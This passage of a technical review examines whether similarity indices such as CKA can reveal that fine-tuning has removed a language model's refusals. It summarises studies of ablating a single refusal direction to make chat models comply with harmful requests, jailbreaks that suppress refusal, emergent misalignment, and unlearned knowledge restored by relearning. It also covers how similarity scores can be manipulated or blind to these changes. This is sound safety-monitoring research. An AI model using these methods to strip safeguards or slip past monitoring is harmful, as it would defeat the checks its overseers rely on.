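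Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024), in *Normalized Space Alignment*, repeated the deletion test on image classifiers. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and again used the distance between the two networks as the threshold. They wanted to test an index of their own, normalized space alignment (NSA), which compares the distances between inputs. The version they used for this test is

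$$\mathrm{NSA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|}{\max_k\|x_k\|}-\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|}{\max_k\|y_k\|}\right|$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the activations of the two networks for input *i*, and 0 is a perfect match. In the first and last layers, CKA detected the deletions after an average of 99 percent of the components were gone, compared with 90.25 percent for NSA and 96 percent for representation topology divergence, an index that compares the shapes of the two point clouds at several scales.

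The result for CKA agrees with the one from BERT, although the network and the kind of data are quite different. It is harder to say whether NSA's lower threshold is an advantage. Ebadulla and colleagues also found that NSA changed less than the other indices between the two networks, so a smaller change was enough to count as detection. The share of deleted components also doesn't measure damage. Raghu and colleagues cut one layer to 25 of its 512 directions with little loss of accuracy. In a layer like that, an index that responds when 90 percent of the components are deleted could be reacting to a harmless change.

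The two teams also disagree about what an index should respond to. Ding and colleagues want it to respond when a deletion affects performance, while Ebadulla and colleagues want it to respond to the loss of high-variance components and tolerate the loss of low-variance ones. If a model's refusals depend on a low-variance direction, an index that meets Ebadulla and colleagues' standard will, by design, miss the loss of those refusals.

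### Raising the score from noise

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos and colleagues started with a matrix of random noise instead of removing information from a good representation. The matrix had the same shape as a set of brain recordings, and they adjusted its entries step by step to make it more similar to the recordings, stopping when the similarity score came close to 1. Along the way, they trained a simple classifier on the artificial data to see whether it could recover the facts that mattered for the animal's task.

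In two of the five experiments that supplied the recordings, monkeys watched a field of colored moving dots, and a cue told them whether to judge the color or the direction of movement. A classifier can recover this cue from the recordings. For the frontal eye field, a brain region involved in eye movements, the researchers raised the CKA between artificial data and the recordings almost to 1, but a classifier still recovered the cue less well from the artificial data than from the recordings. The same happened when they maximized the fit of an ordinary linear regression. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, had this problem at some settings even when they tested its predictions on held-out conditions.

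Cloos and colleagues measured the similarity score at which the classifier had covered 90 percent of the distance from chance to its accuracy on the real recordings. For recordings from the prefrontal cortex, which come from a very similar task, this score ranged from below 0.5 for some indices to almost 1 for others. It also varied with the data. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal recordings, but the threshold was about 0.8 for those from the frontal eye field.

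A smaller experiment shows why CKA did so poorly. The researchers built a target with only two principal components and tracked how well the noise matched each one during optimization. When the two had equal variance, the noise matched both at about the same time, whichever index they maximized. As they shrank the second component, noise optimized for CKA matched it only after the score was already very high, while noise optimized for Procrustes similarity matched it much earlier. When they replaced the brain recordings with random numbers whose components had the same variances, the curves hardly changed. The pattern therefore comes from how the variance is distributed and has little to do with brains, so it is reasonable to expect the same in a language model's layers when a few components hold most of the variance.

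Cloos and colleagues warn that their results reflect the optimization method as well as the index. The method starts from noise, finds the large components first, and stops before it reaches the small ones. Fine-tuning starts at a score of exactly 1 and moves away from it, and nothing in this experiment suggests that fine-tuning loses the small components first. The experiment does show that data can lack a task variable and still have a CKA close to 1 with data that contain it.

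It is unclear why some of the artificial datasets allowed better decoding than the recordings they imitated. The researchers suspected that the optimization had removed noise, but deleting low-variance components from the recordings did not improve decoding as much.

### Lowering the score without losing function

CKA can also err in the other direction, when the score is low although the network works as well as before. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied a simple alteration that has this effect. They take a representation *X*, choose a group *S* of its inputs, and move the activations of that group a distance *c* in a single direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the altered version approaches

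$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y_c)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{R_X}$$

Here $\rho$ is the group's share of all inputs, $\bar x_S$ is the average of the group's original activations, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of all activations after centering, and $R_X$ is the participation ratio of *X*. If the group is a single input of typical length, out of 10,000 inputs with a participation ratio of 20, the limit is about 0.0004. Moving one point far enough can therefore take CKA from 1 to almost 0 while the other 9,999 points stay where they were.

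Such a move does not always change what the network does. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move, that layer computes the same result as before.

Davari and colleagues tested the formula on the representations of 10,000 training images in an image classifier's last layer before the output. They first fitted a linear classifier to these representations, and it sorted about 91 percent of the images correctly into ten classes. Then they moved the representations of one whole class in a direction that crossed none of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered versions soon dropped to near 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted more than 90 percent of the images correctly in both. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but only when it was moved much farther. The whole-class result is more worrying, because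 training could plausibly push one class further from the rest.

For the team with the chat model, a sudden drop in CKA could therefore come from one prompt with unusual activations. They can check by leaving out each prompt in turn and recomputing the score. An outlier can also keep the score high. If both versions of the model give one prompt the same extreme activations, that prompt dominates both similarity tables, and CKA stays near 1 almost regardless of how the other prompts' activations change. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few such dominant inputs.

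They also used training to manipulate the score. Starting from a classifier with an accuracy of 85.9 percent, they trained it further to keep its outputs the same while bringing the CKA between its layers to chosen values. When they made all the layers as dissimilar as possible, accuracy fell only to 85.4 percent. When they made all the layers as similar as possible, it fell to 85.5 percent. They could even make the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On distorted images, which the network hadn't seen in training, average accuracy fell from 66.0 to 65.5 percent in the worst of the three main cases. A vision transformer lost more accuracy, dropping from 88.7 to 85.2 percent when they minimized the similarity between its blocks.

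These scores compare layers within one network, so they are not a direct before-and-after comparison. But they show that ordinary gradient training can reach very different CKA values with nearly the same outputs. Davari and colleagues found that in one of the manipulated networks, training had moved part of a single class far away from the other images. This is the method their formula describes, although they had not specified it in the training.

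Another of their experiments produced the error that matters more for safety, a high score between networks with different abilities. They compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had fairly high CKA in both comparisons, but their filters looked completely different, and linear probes trained on those layers did not reach similar accuracy.

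Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that some of their alterations may never occur in many applications. They advise the most caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was produced, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet, and they recommend using several similarity indices together.

### From deliberate changes to trained ones

Artificial alterations show what an index can miss and, because the researcher knows the cause, why. They can't show how often fine-tuning makes such changes. Nothing about gradient descent makes it delete components in order of size. It changes many layers at once, and later layers can adapt to the earlier layers' new outputs. Deleting components at one layer while keeping the rest of the network fixed prevents this adaptation, so it may do more harm than training that changes the layer by the same amount.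 But training that rewards a model for answering harmful requests could concentrate its changes on exactly the directions that produce refusals, which deleting components from the smallest up would reach only by accident.

To study differences that come from training, researchers need a collection of trained models. Ding and colleagues assembled several, along with sets of representations that they had altered themselves, and applied the same procedure to each:

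1. They measured one ability for every representation in the set, such as the accuracy of a probe or of the whole model on an unusual test.
2. They took the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the representations furthest from the reference also differ most in accuracy, and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

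The table gives the Spearman rank correlations. Where the researchers tested several layers separately, it gives the average.

| What varies | Ability measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer of BERT | probe: sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
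| Fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed of image networks | distorted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | not computed |

CKA performed slightly better than the other measures when the differences came mostly from layer depth, but clearly worse when they came from deleted components. Procrustes distance always performed close to the best, so Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for better indices.

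The benchmark with misleading sentence pairs comes closest to the chat model's situation. It uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, fine-tuned on the same task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies do about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60 percent on misleading pairs, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentences only, yet the distances gave some indication of which models would fail on the misleading pairs. This is evidence in favor of similarity indices, since a team usually can't foresee every kind of prompt on which a model may go wrong.

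However, the correlation is too weak to certify an individual model. A value of 0.46 means that CKA accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. The correlation also depended heavily on the layer. For CKA it was 0.66 at layer 7 but 0.19 at layer 12, the last layer, where PWCCA still reached 0.57 and Procrustes distance 0.47. The 100 copies also show why a team should test the behavior of any model it uses for a baseline. They share their origin, training task and ordinary accuracy, but a team that assumed they all behave alike would have set a threshold wide enough to include models that fail completely on the misleading pairs.

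Every index failed or nearly failed on the last three rows of the table. Ding and colleagues present these collections as a challenge for future work. The two text rows use 100 smaller BERT models, with ten fine-tuning seeds for each of ten pretraining seeds. For the sentence pairs with numbers, the correlations at most layers were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The image row averages over 19 kinds of distortion. For images with altered contrast, the correlation was negative, at −0.23 for Procrustes distance and −0.15 for CKA.

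Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that an index may work less well when the models differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. This would not affect a team whose two models share their pretraining. The second is that accuracy varied less in these collections than on the misleading pairs, and smaller differences are harder to detect. This would affect the team if, for example, fine-tuning had lowered the model's refusal rate from 98 to 90 percent instead of eliminating refusals.

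## Intervention experiments: how few internal directions can decide a behavior

The four-component example assumed that one small component decides whether a model refuses. Researchers test whether real models work this way by changing selected activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. Unlike a probe, this kind of intervention can show that the model uses a direction. If changing the activations along one direction changes a behavior, the behavior depends on that direction, however little of the variance it explains.

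### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. In each model, the researchers found a single direction they could remove from the activations to make the model answer such requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga replied that yoga could be dangerous.

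A second test measured how often the models complied with 159 harmful requests. Three Qwen models complied with 7 to 10 percent of the requests before the intervention and 78 to 84 percent after it. Three Llama 2 models complied with almost none before the intervention and 61 to 80 percent after it. With Llama 2's standard system prompt, a set of standing instructions to be safe, they complied with only 4 to 23 percent after the intervention. The same system prompt gave the Qwen models little or no protection. Llama 2 therefore probably has some way of producing a safe answer that doesn't depend on the direction.

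General ability hardly changed. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and grade-school math moved by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The side effects were small partly because Arditi and colleagues ruled out candidate directions whose removal changed the models' behavior on harmless prompts too much. The result still shows that a model can lose most of its refusals and keep nearly all of its measured ability.

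Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and warn that it may not apply to larger or proprietary models. They don't claim to know what the direction represents. It could stand for refusal, harm or danger, or something people have no word for.

### Several directions and shifting circuits

Later researchers found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of these results. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that cones of directions control refusal. A cone contains every positive combination of a few basic directions, so infinitely many directions affect whether a model refuses. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, suppressed the refusal but left the internal signal of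 harmfulness in place. A probe for harmful prompts could therefore remain accurate after a model has stopped refusing them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, missing abilities, and unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content-policy refusals resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. An analysis of the models' internal features suggested that this happens because all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while the features specific to each kind mainly affect the style of the refusal. One direction can therefore control refusals in practice even if it isn't the only one involved.

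In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits instead of directions. A circuit is a small set of a model's components that can produce a behavior by itself. They examined Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B before any safety training, when the models refused 16 to 48 percent of a set of harmful requests. In each model, they found a circuit that contained less than 1 percent of the parameters and refused all of these requests when run alone. When they disabled the circuit, the rest of the model refused none. However, refusing every harmful request doesn't show that the isolated circuit can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

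Yu and colleagues then gave Llama 3 8B safety training and searched for the circuit again at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous result. The overlap between consecutive circuits, where 1 means identical components, fell from 0.98 to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. They interpret this as gradual drift. However, independent searches at one checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 0.26 and could each produce refusals. Since different searches can find different working circuits, some of the apparent drift could come from the search. The low overlap also suggests that a model has redundant ways of refusing. If fine-tuning damages one, another may still work, so a team that monitors only the circuit it found before fine-tuning could misjudge whether the model still refuses.

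### Old features with new triggers

A model may not need new directions to learn to refuse. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, many of them interpretable. Each SAE had 65,536 features and was trained on one of six base models (models before chat training), then applied to the corresponding chat model. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by only about 7 to 9 percent.

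One possible explanation is that the base and chat models have similar activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues compared the two models' activations on the same tokens of ordinary text. The median share of tokens with a cosine similarity below 0.9 was 13 to 17 percent, depending on the layer. Even for these tokens, the base model's features described the chat model's activations fairly well, but the features active in the two models often differed. The proportion of active features they shared ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

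The causal test used one chat model, Gemma 2 2B. The researchers selected the 64 existing features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, and combined them into an approximation of the model's refusal direction. Removing this approximation cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as much as removing the refusal direction itself. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The researchers then repeated the removal test with 64 features chosen by their response to harmful prompts in the *base* model. Only 5 of these were also in the first set, and removing the resulting direction left about 70 percent of the responses safe. So chat training apparently made a different set of existing features respond to harmful requests, and the refusals depended on them.

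The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the refusal direction, an angle of about 59 degrees. Two directions this different had nearly the same effect, which fits a cone better than a single line. However, the evidence that these features cause refusals comes from one small model, and Galichin and colleagues say their account isn't exhaustive.

### Shared directions and heads in misaligned models

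Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow field can also make it give harmful answers in unrelated fields, an effect called emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for this behavior in independently fine-tuned models, and showed that interventions based on one model could suppress the behavior in another.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether emergently misaligned models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. On prompts outside these fields, 27 to 35 percent of the answers were misaligned. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and the researchers looked for heads that pushed each copy's activations toward its misalignment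 direction. Of 368 candidates, they kept the top five in each copy, and three heads appeared in all three lists.

To test whether the heads mattered, they replaced the outputs of each copy's five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
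|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent as before. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, the transplanted outputs restored between 59 and 119 percent of the heads' original effect on the copy's preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore have similar effects in all three copies. However, the table is based on only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and the researchers derived all three misalignment directions from the medical copy's example answers, so the copies may be somewhat less similar than they appear.

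Fine-tuning moved the activations only slightly along the misalignment direction. At the layer where the researchers traced this movement, the activations' cosine similarity with the direction rose by an average of 0.07 to 0.09 at the end of the prompt. It rose on all ten validation prompts in all three copies. If emergent misalignment is mostly a shift common to all prompts, centering would remove that shift and the similarity indices could all miss it. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test this, and the shift wasn't exactly equal across prompts, so some of it would remain after centering.

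### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. Several defenses against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety occupies its own subspace (the set of all combinations of some chosen directions), which developers could protect while the rest of the model learns. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no such subspace.

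In their first experiments, they identified the largest directions in the weight change that alignment training had produced. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models further, either on math problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. The directions strengthened the effects of both kinds of training, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. When the researchers kept the part along the top quarter of the directions in Llama 2 7B, harmfulness rose from 1.74 to 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.91 for the same number of random directions. Math accuracy rose from 20 to 24 percent, compared with 23 percent for random directions. The advantage for math was larger in Llama 3.2 1B, where accuracy rose from 13 to 21 percent, compared with 16 or 17 percent for random directions.

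They also mixed harmful examples into the math data and tried to filter out the harm by removing the alignment directions from the resulting weight change. This made the models less harmful but also worse at math. When they compared the largest directions of the weight changes, those from alignment and harmful training were never the most similar pair. In the aligned models, the changes from math training and harmful training overlapped most.

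In a final experiment, the researchers ran 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models, found the subspace that held most of each set's activations, and measured how much these subspaces overlapped. The subspaces for the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the math subspace.

The weight experiments are good evidence that developers can't protect safety by blocking changes along the largest directions of an alignment update. The activation experiment is weaker evidence about refusal, because two sets of prompts can differ decisively and still occupy the same subspace. In the four-component example, harmful and harmless prompts use the same four directions, so the overlap between their subspaces is 1, although the third component separates them perfectly. The overlap measure also starts with the directions that hold the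 most activation, so it has some of CKA's insensitivity to small ones.

Ponkshe and colleagues say their findings are compatible with the single-direction results. They accept that some directions strongly affect refusal at particular layers of a given model, but deny that these directions form a unique subspace that concerns only safety and survives further training. The drifting circuits in Llama 3 8B support their view that such a subspace does not survive further training. However, if changing a model's safety always reduced its general ability, Arditi and colleagues should have seen larger losses on their knowledge and math tests.

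### What each view predicts for CKA

Suppose fine-tuning removes one refusal direction from a layer and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. A refusal direction doesn't have to be a principal component, but the deletion formula still gives a lower limit. If $\nu$ is the variance along the direction, on the same scale as the component variances $\lambda_i$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\;\ge\;\sqrt{1-\frac{\nu^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

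A direction whose variance is 10 percent of $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}$ leaves CKA at 0.995 or above. At 50 percent, the limit falls to 0.866.

If a single direction decides a behavior, fine-tuning that removes it will leave CKA high only if activations vary little along that direction, and they may vary a lot. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that the activations of harmful prompts pointed much more strongly along the refusal direction than those of harmless prompts. On a test set with equal numbers of both, this gap could make refusal one of the larger sources of variance, and its loss would then be visible in the score. The loss would be nearly invisible if the test set had few harmful prompts. The interventions measured what models output, so they don't show how much variance refusal directions usually have.

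Small changes in CKA are harder to interpret if several directions can each produce refusals. Suppose a model can refuse using either of two principal components, each with a variance of 10 percent on the same scale. Deleting one gives a CKA of 0.995 and leaves the refusals intact, while deleting both gives 0.990 and ends them. The score alone doesn't show when the behavior disappears, and an unrelated change elsewhere in the layer could easily lower CKA by another 0.005.

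Under feature drift, the change should depend on the prompt. When an existing feature begins to respond to harmful prompts, the activations of harmless prompts can stay nearly the same, so CKA computed only on harmless text may miss the change. CKA is also symmetric, so it gives the same score whether a component is added or removed. In the four-component example, the score would be 0.9992 both when safety training adds the refusal component and when later fine-tuning deletes it.

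Ponkshe and colleagues' view that safety is entangled with general ability leads to a different problem. If both depend on the same high-variance directions, fine-tuning that damages safety may lower CKA noticeably, but harmless training on math problems would also change those directions and could lower the score just as much. CKA would then be sensitive to the loss of safety but not specific to it, in Ding and colleagues' terms. A model that had lost its refusals could score within the range of well-behaved ones. Finding out which problem is more common requires scores from models that have lost their refusals.

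### Where models change and where it matters

Teams often compute CKA layer by layer and focus on the layers where it drops most. This makes sense only if the layers that change most also matter most for behavior. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) examines this assumption in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on sentiment classification, translation and question answering, with two datasets for each task.

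For every layer, they measured how much fine-tuning had changed the attention patterns, which describe how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. In a supplementary analysis, they computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models. By this measure, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers, in all models and on all tasks.

The researchers used edge attribution patching to estimate how much the fine-tuned model's performance depended on each connection between its components. Because this method relies on an approximation, they checked it with direct interventions. Replacing the signals on the 400 highest-ranked connections with signals from corrupted inputs lowered performance by 79 to 86 percent, while doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67 percent.

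The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers that changed most were often not those with the most important connections, and Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak. They mainly compared plots of the two quantities across layers rather than computing a correlation coefficient, and none of their tasks involved safety. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the layer with the lowest CKA is responsible for a change in behavior. A late layer may change a lot because the new task requires a different answer format, while a small change in an earlier layer affects which answer the model gives.

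Li and colleagues also tested whether changes to important components can damage other skills. They froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine tests, the model did better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning, with relative gains of 2 to 84 percent. Some of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from changes to the shared components.

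## Before-and-after measurements: lost knowledge and new skills

In an intervention experiment, researchers choose which activations to change. To see how ordinary training affects CKA, they have to use it to compare a real model before and after training, and test what both versions can do. Researchers have done this with models that lost knowledge and with models that gained a skill, and in both cases CKA could stay very close to 1.

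### Knowledge suppressed by unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records or dangerous instructions. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is other data on which the model should work as well as before. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked whether unlearning erases knowledge or only suppresses it.

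The main model was Yi-6B, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and the forget set was scientific abstracts and computer code. The simplest of the six main methods was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the text in the forget set less likely. After one unlearning request, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 percent to between 58.2 and 65.4 percent, depending on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

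For this method, Xu and colleagues computed linear CKA between the original and unlearned models at every layer, using inputs from the forget set. The scores were all nearly 1.0. They don't say which token's activations they compared. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models once on the whole forget set, which they call relearning. Accuracy often returned to about 77 percent, and CKA was again nearly 1.0. The scores therefore barely reflected a drop in accuracy of 13 to 21 percentage points, even on the kind of text where the drop occurred.

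Gradient ascent lowered retain-set accuracy from 65.5 percent to between 49.5 and 54.0 percent, so the model with a CKA near 1 had lost a good deal of general ability as well as the targeted knowledge. Xu and colleagues describe the damage to the retain set as modest, which is true of most of their methods but not of gradient ascent.

In a harsher test, Yi-6B received 100 unlearning requests in a row. The table shows its accuracy on the forget set and on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9 percent on the forget set and 39.6 percent on GSM8K.

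| Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | GSM8K, after unlearning | GSM8K, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 12.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 39.9% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Just after unlearning, the models in the last two rows both fail almost completely, and it is hard to tell from their accuracy that only one will recover. CKA does separate them. Xu and colleagues associate recoverable collapses with scores near 1, while at the highest learning rate CKA fell close to zero in most layers and stayed low after relearning. This is their best evidence that a high score correctly indicates suppressed rather than erased knowledge.

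The connection between similarity and recoverability is weaker when the unlearning method varies. Xu and colleagues also made Qwen 2.5 7B unlearn a set of math problems, using gradient ascent and a gentler method called negative preference optimization. At the highest learning rate, the gentler method kept CKA considerably higher than gradient ascent did, but the model did not recover its lost ability. Its GSM8K score fell from 80.1 to 0.2 percent after six unlearning requests and was 0.0 percent after relearning.

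### What a model retains and what it does

Here, a model retains knowledge if a little training can bring it back, whether or not the model can use that knowledge now. Xu and colleagues call accuracy misleading because a model can score low and still retain the knowledge. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge, since an attacker with access to the weights could restore it with a little training.

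Accuracy is still the right measure of current behavior. In another run with 100 requests, gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy to zero. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge by paraphrasing the inputs, adding a jailbreak prefix, putting five forget-set examples in the prompt, and compressing the weights to four bits. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03 percent, but relearning raised it to 78.2 percent. Someone who could only send prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

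The same distinction applies to the team's fine-tuned chat model. If the model no longer refuses harmful requests and CKA is still 0.99, the refusals might be easy to restore, but until someone restores them, the model will answer those requests.

Even for retained knowledge, the evidence comes mainly from relearning rather than from CKA. By the deletion formula, erasing a small component that held the only record of some facts would also leave CKA near 1. Relearning tests more directly whether the facts are still there, although it has a problem of its own, because training on the forget set could simply teach the facts again. To check this, Xu and colleagues varied the amount and type of data:

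| Relearning data | Accuracy with 10% as much data as the forget set | Accuracy with 100% as much |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.3% | 79.2% |
| Retain set | 0.05% | 75.9% |
| Unrelated text | 0.02% | 65.7% |

A model can't learn the contents of the forget set from unrelated text, so the recovery to 65.7 percent suggests that much of what the model had lost was still stored in some form. But the recovery doesn't show that the model retained those particular documents. The unlearned model had lost nearly all its language ability, and a model with good general ability would probably do fairly well on scientific abstracts and code it had never seen. The ideal comparison is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, but training one is too expensive for most studies of large language models.

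Xu and colleagues never made a model forget in a way that both resisted relearning on the forget set and left its other abilities intact. They came closest with a method that updates only the most influential weights, which lowered Yi-6B's accuracy to 37.8 percent on the forget set and 55.9 percent on the retain set. Relearning on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9 percent. But in the table above, relearning on data from outside the forget set also restored accuracy slowly, so this result doesn't establish that the knowledge was gone.

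### How accuracy can fall while the layers look the same

The explanation that Xu and colleagues offer is that accuracy is very sensitive to small weight changes near the output. A model chooses between two possible next tokens, *a* and *b*, by comparing their scores, or logits. Leaving aside a final normalization step, the gap between the logits is

$$\Delta=(w_a-w_b)^\top h$$

where *h* is the last layer's activation vector and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens. If the model gives the correct token *a* a probability of 55 percent and *b* 45 percent, the gap is 0.2. Lowering it by 0.3 changes the probabilities to 47.5 and 52.5 percent, and the model now predicts the wrong token. The probabilities have moved by less than eight points, but the answer changes from correct to incorrect.

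Unlearning can produce this shift by changing $w_a$ and $w_b$, which leaves CKA at 1 in every layer. It can also change $h$ slightly in the direction $w_a-w_b$, which lowers CKA only through the variance of that change. Both are consistent with a score of nearly 1.0, so the CKA results can't distinguish them. Restoring the original output matrix in the unlearned model would be a simple test. If accuracy returns, the important change was in that matrix.

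The choice of prompts may also have hidden some changes. Xu and colleagues computed the main scores on forget-set inputs alone. In other runs they used the retain set and unrelated text, each separately. Centering would therefore hide any shift common to all forget-set inputs, which a matrix with rows from another set as well would reveal.

### Image classifiers that forget only at the output

Retraining from scratch is practical for image classifiers, so researchers can compare a model that has unlearned some data with one that never saw it. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) started with a ResNet-50, an image network trained on the 1.28 million pictures and 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They used several unlearning methods to remove 100 randomly chosen classes, and also trained a new network on the other 900.

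To judge the outputs, they measured accuracy on training and test images of both the forgotten and the retained classes. For each of these four sets, they took the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained network, subtracted it from 1, and multiplied the four results. A product of 1 means the two networks have the same accuracy on every set. By this measure, the methods appeared to work, because the gap to the retrained network was shrinking.

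CKA compared the networks' features, the activations from which the final classifier computes its answer, rather than their outputs. By this measure, however, every unlearned network was more similar to the original network than to the retrained one. The methods also ranked differently by CKA than by accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that current methods either ruin the features altogether or modify the classifier and leave the features largely unchanged.

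The high CKA is correct for the networks with a modified classifier, because their features haven't changed much. But their behavior has changed a lot, since they no longer assign images to the forgotten classes. Kim and colleagues cite a more direct check of what such a network retains, in which Lee and colleagues (2025) freeze the features and train a new linear classifier on them. If the new classifier recognizes the forgotten classes, the features still contain the information.

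Similarity to the original network is weaker evidence of incomplete forgetting than Kim and colleagues suggest. They argue that a truly effective method should produce a network indistinguishable from the retrained one. But an unlearned network starts from the original's weights, while the retrained network is trained separately, and separately trained networks differ even when they learn from the same data. An unlearned network could therefore stay closer to the original than to the retrained one even after losing all information about the forgotten classes. Comparing the retrained network with a second one retrained from scratch would show how much similarity to expect between networks trained without those classes.

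Random forgetting has another weakness, which Kim and colleagues point out. If classes similar to the removed ones remain, the network can keep much of the same knowledge through them. Kim and colleagues therefore propose removing classes that closely resemble those in a later task, so that really forgetting the removed classes would require noticeably different features.

### New skills after reinforcement learning

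Similarity scores can also be high when training adds a skill. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed language models through two stages of training. In the first, mid-training, a base model learned from about 27 billion more tokens of math, code, science and general text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems, and training made attempts that earned a reward more likely.

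They computed CKA for three 8-billion-parameter models: Granite 3.3, LLaMA 3.1 and Nemotron-H, which combines attention with another type of layer, Mamba. The inputs were 200 texts each from Wikipedia, C4 (a collection of web pages) and GSM8K (math problems). At every layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens of a text, so each row of the matrix represented a whole text rather than its last token.

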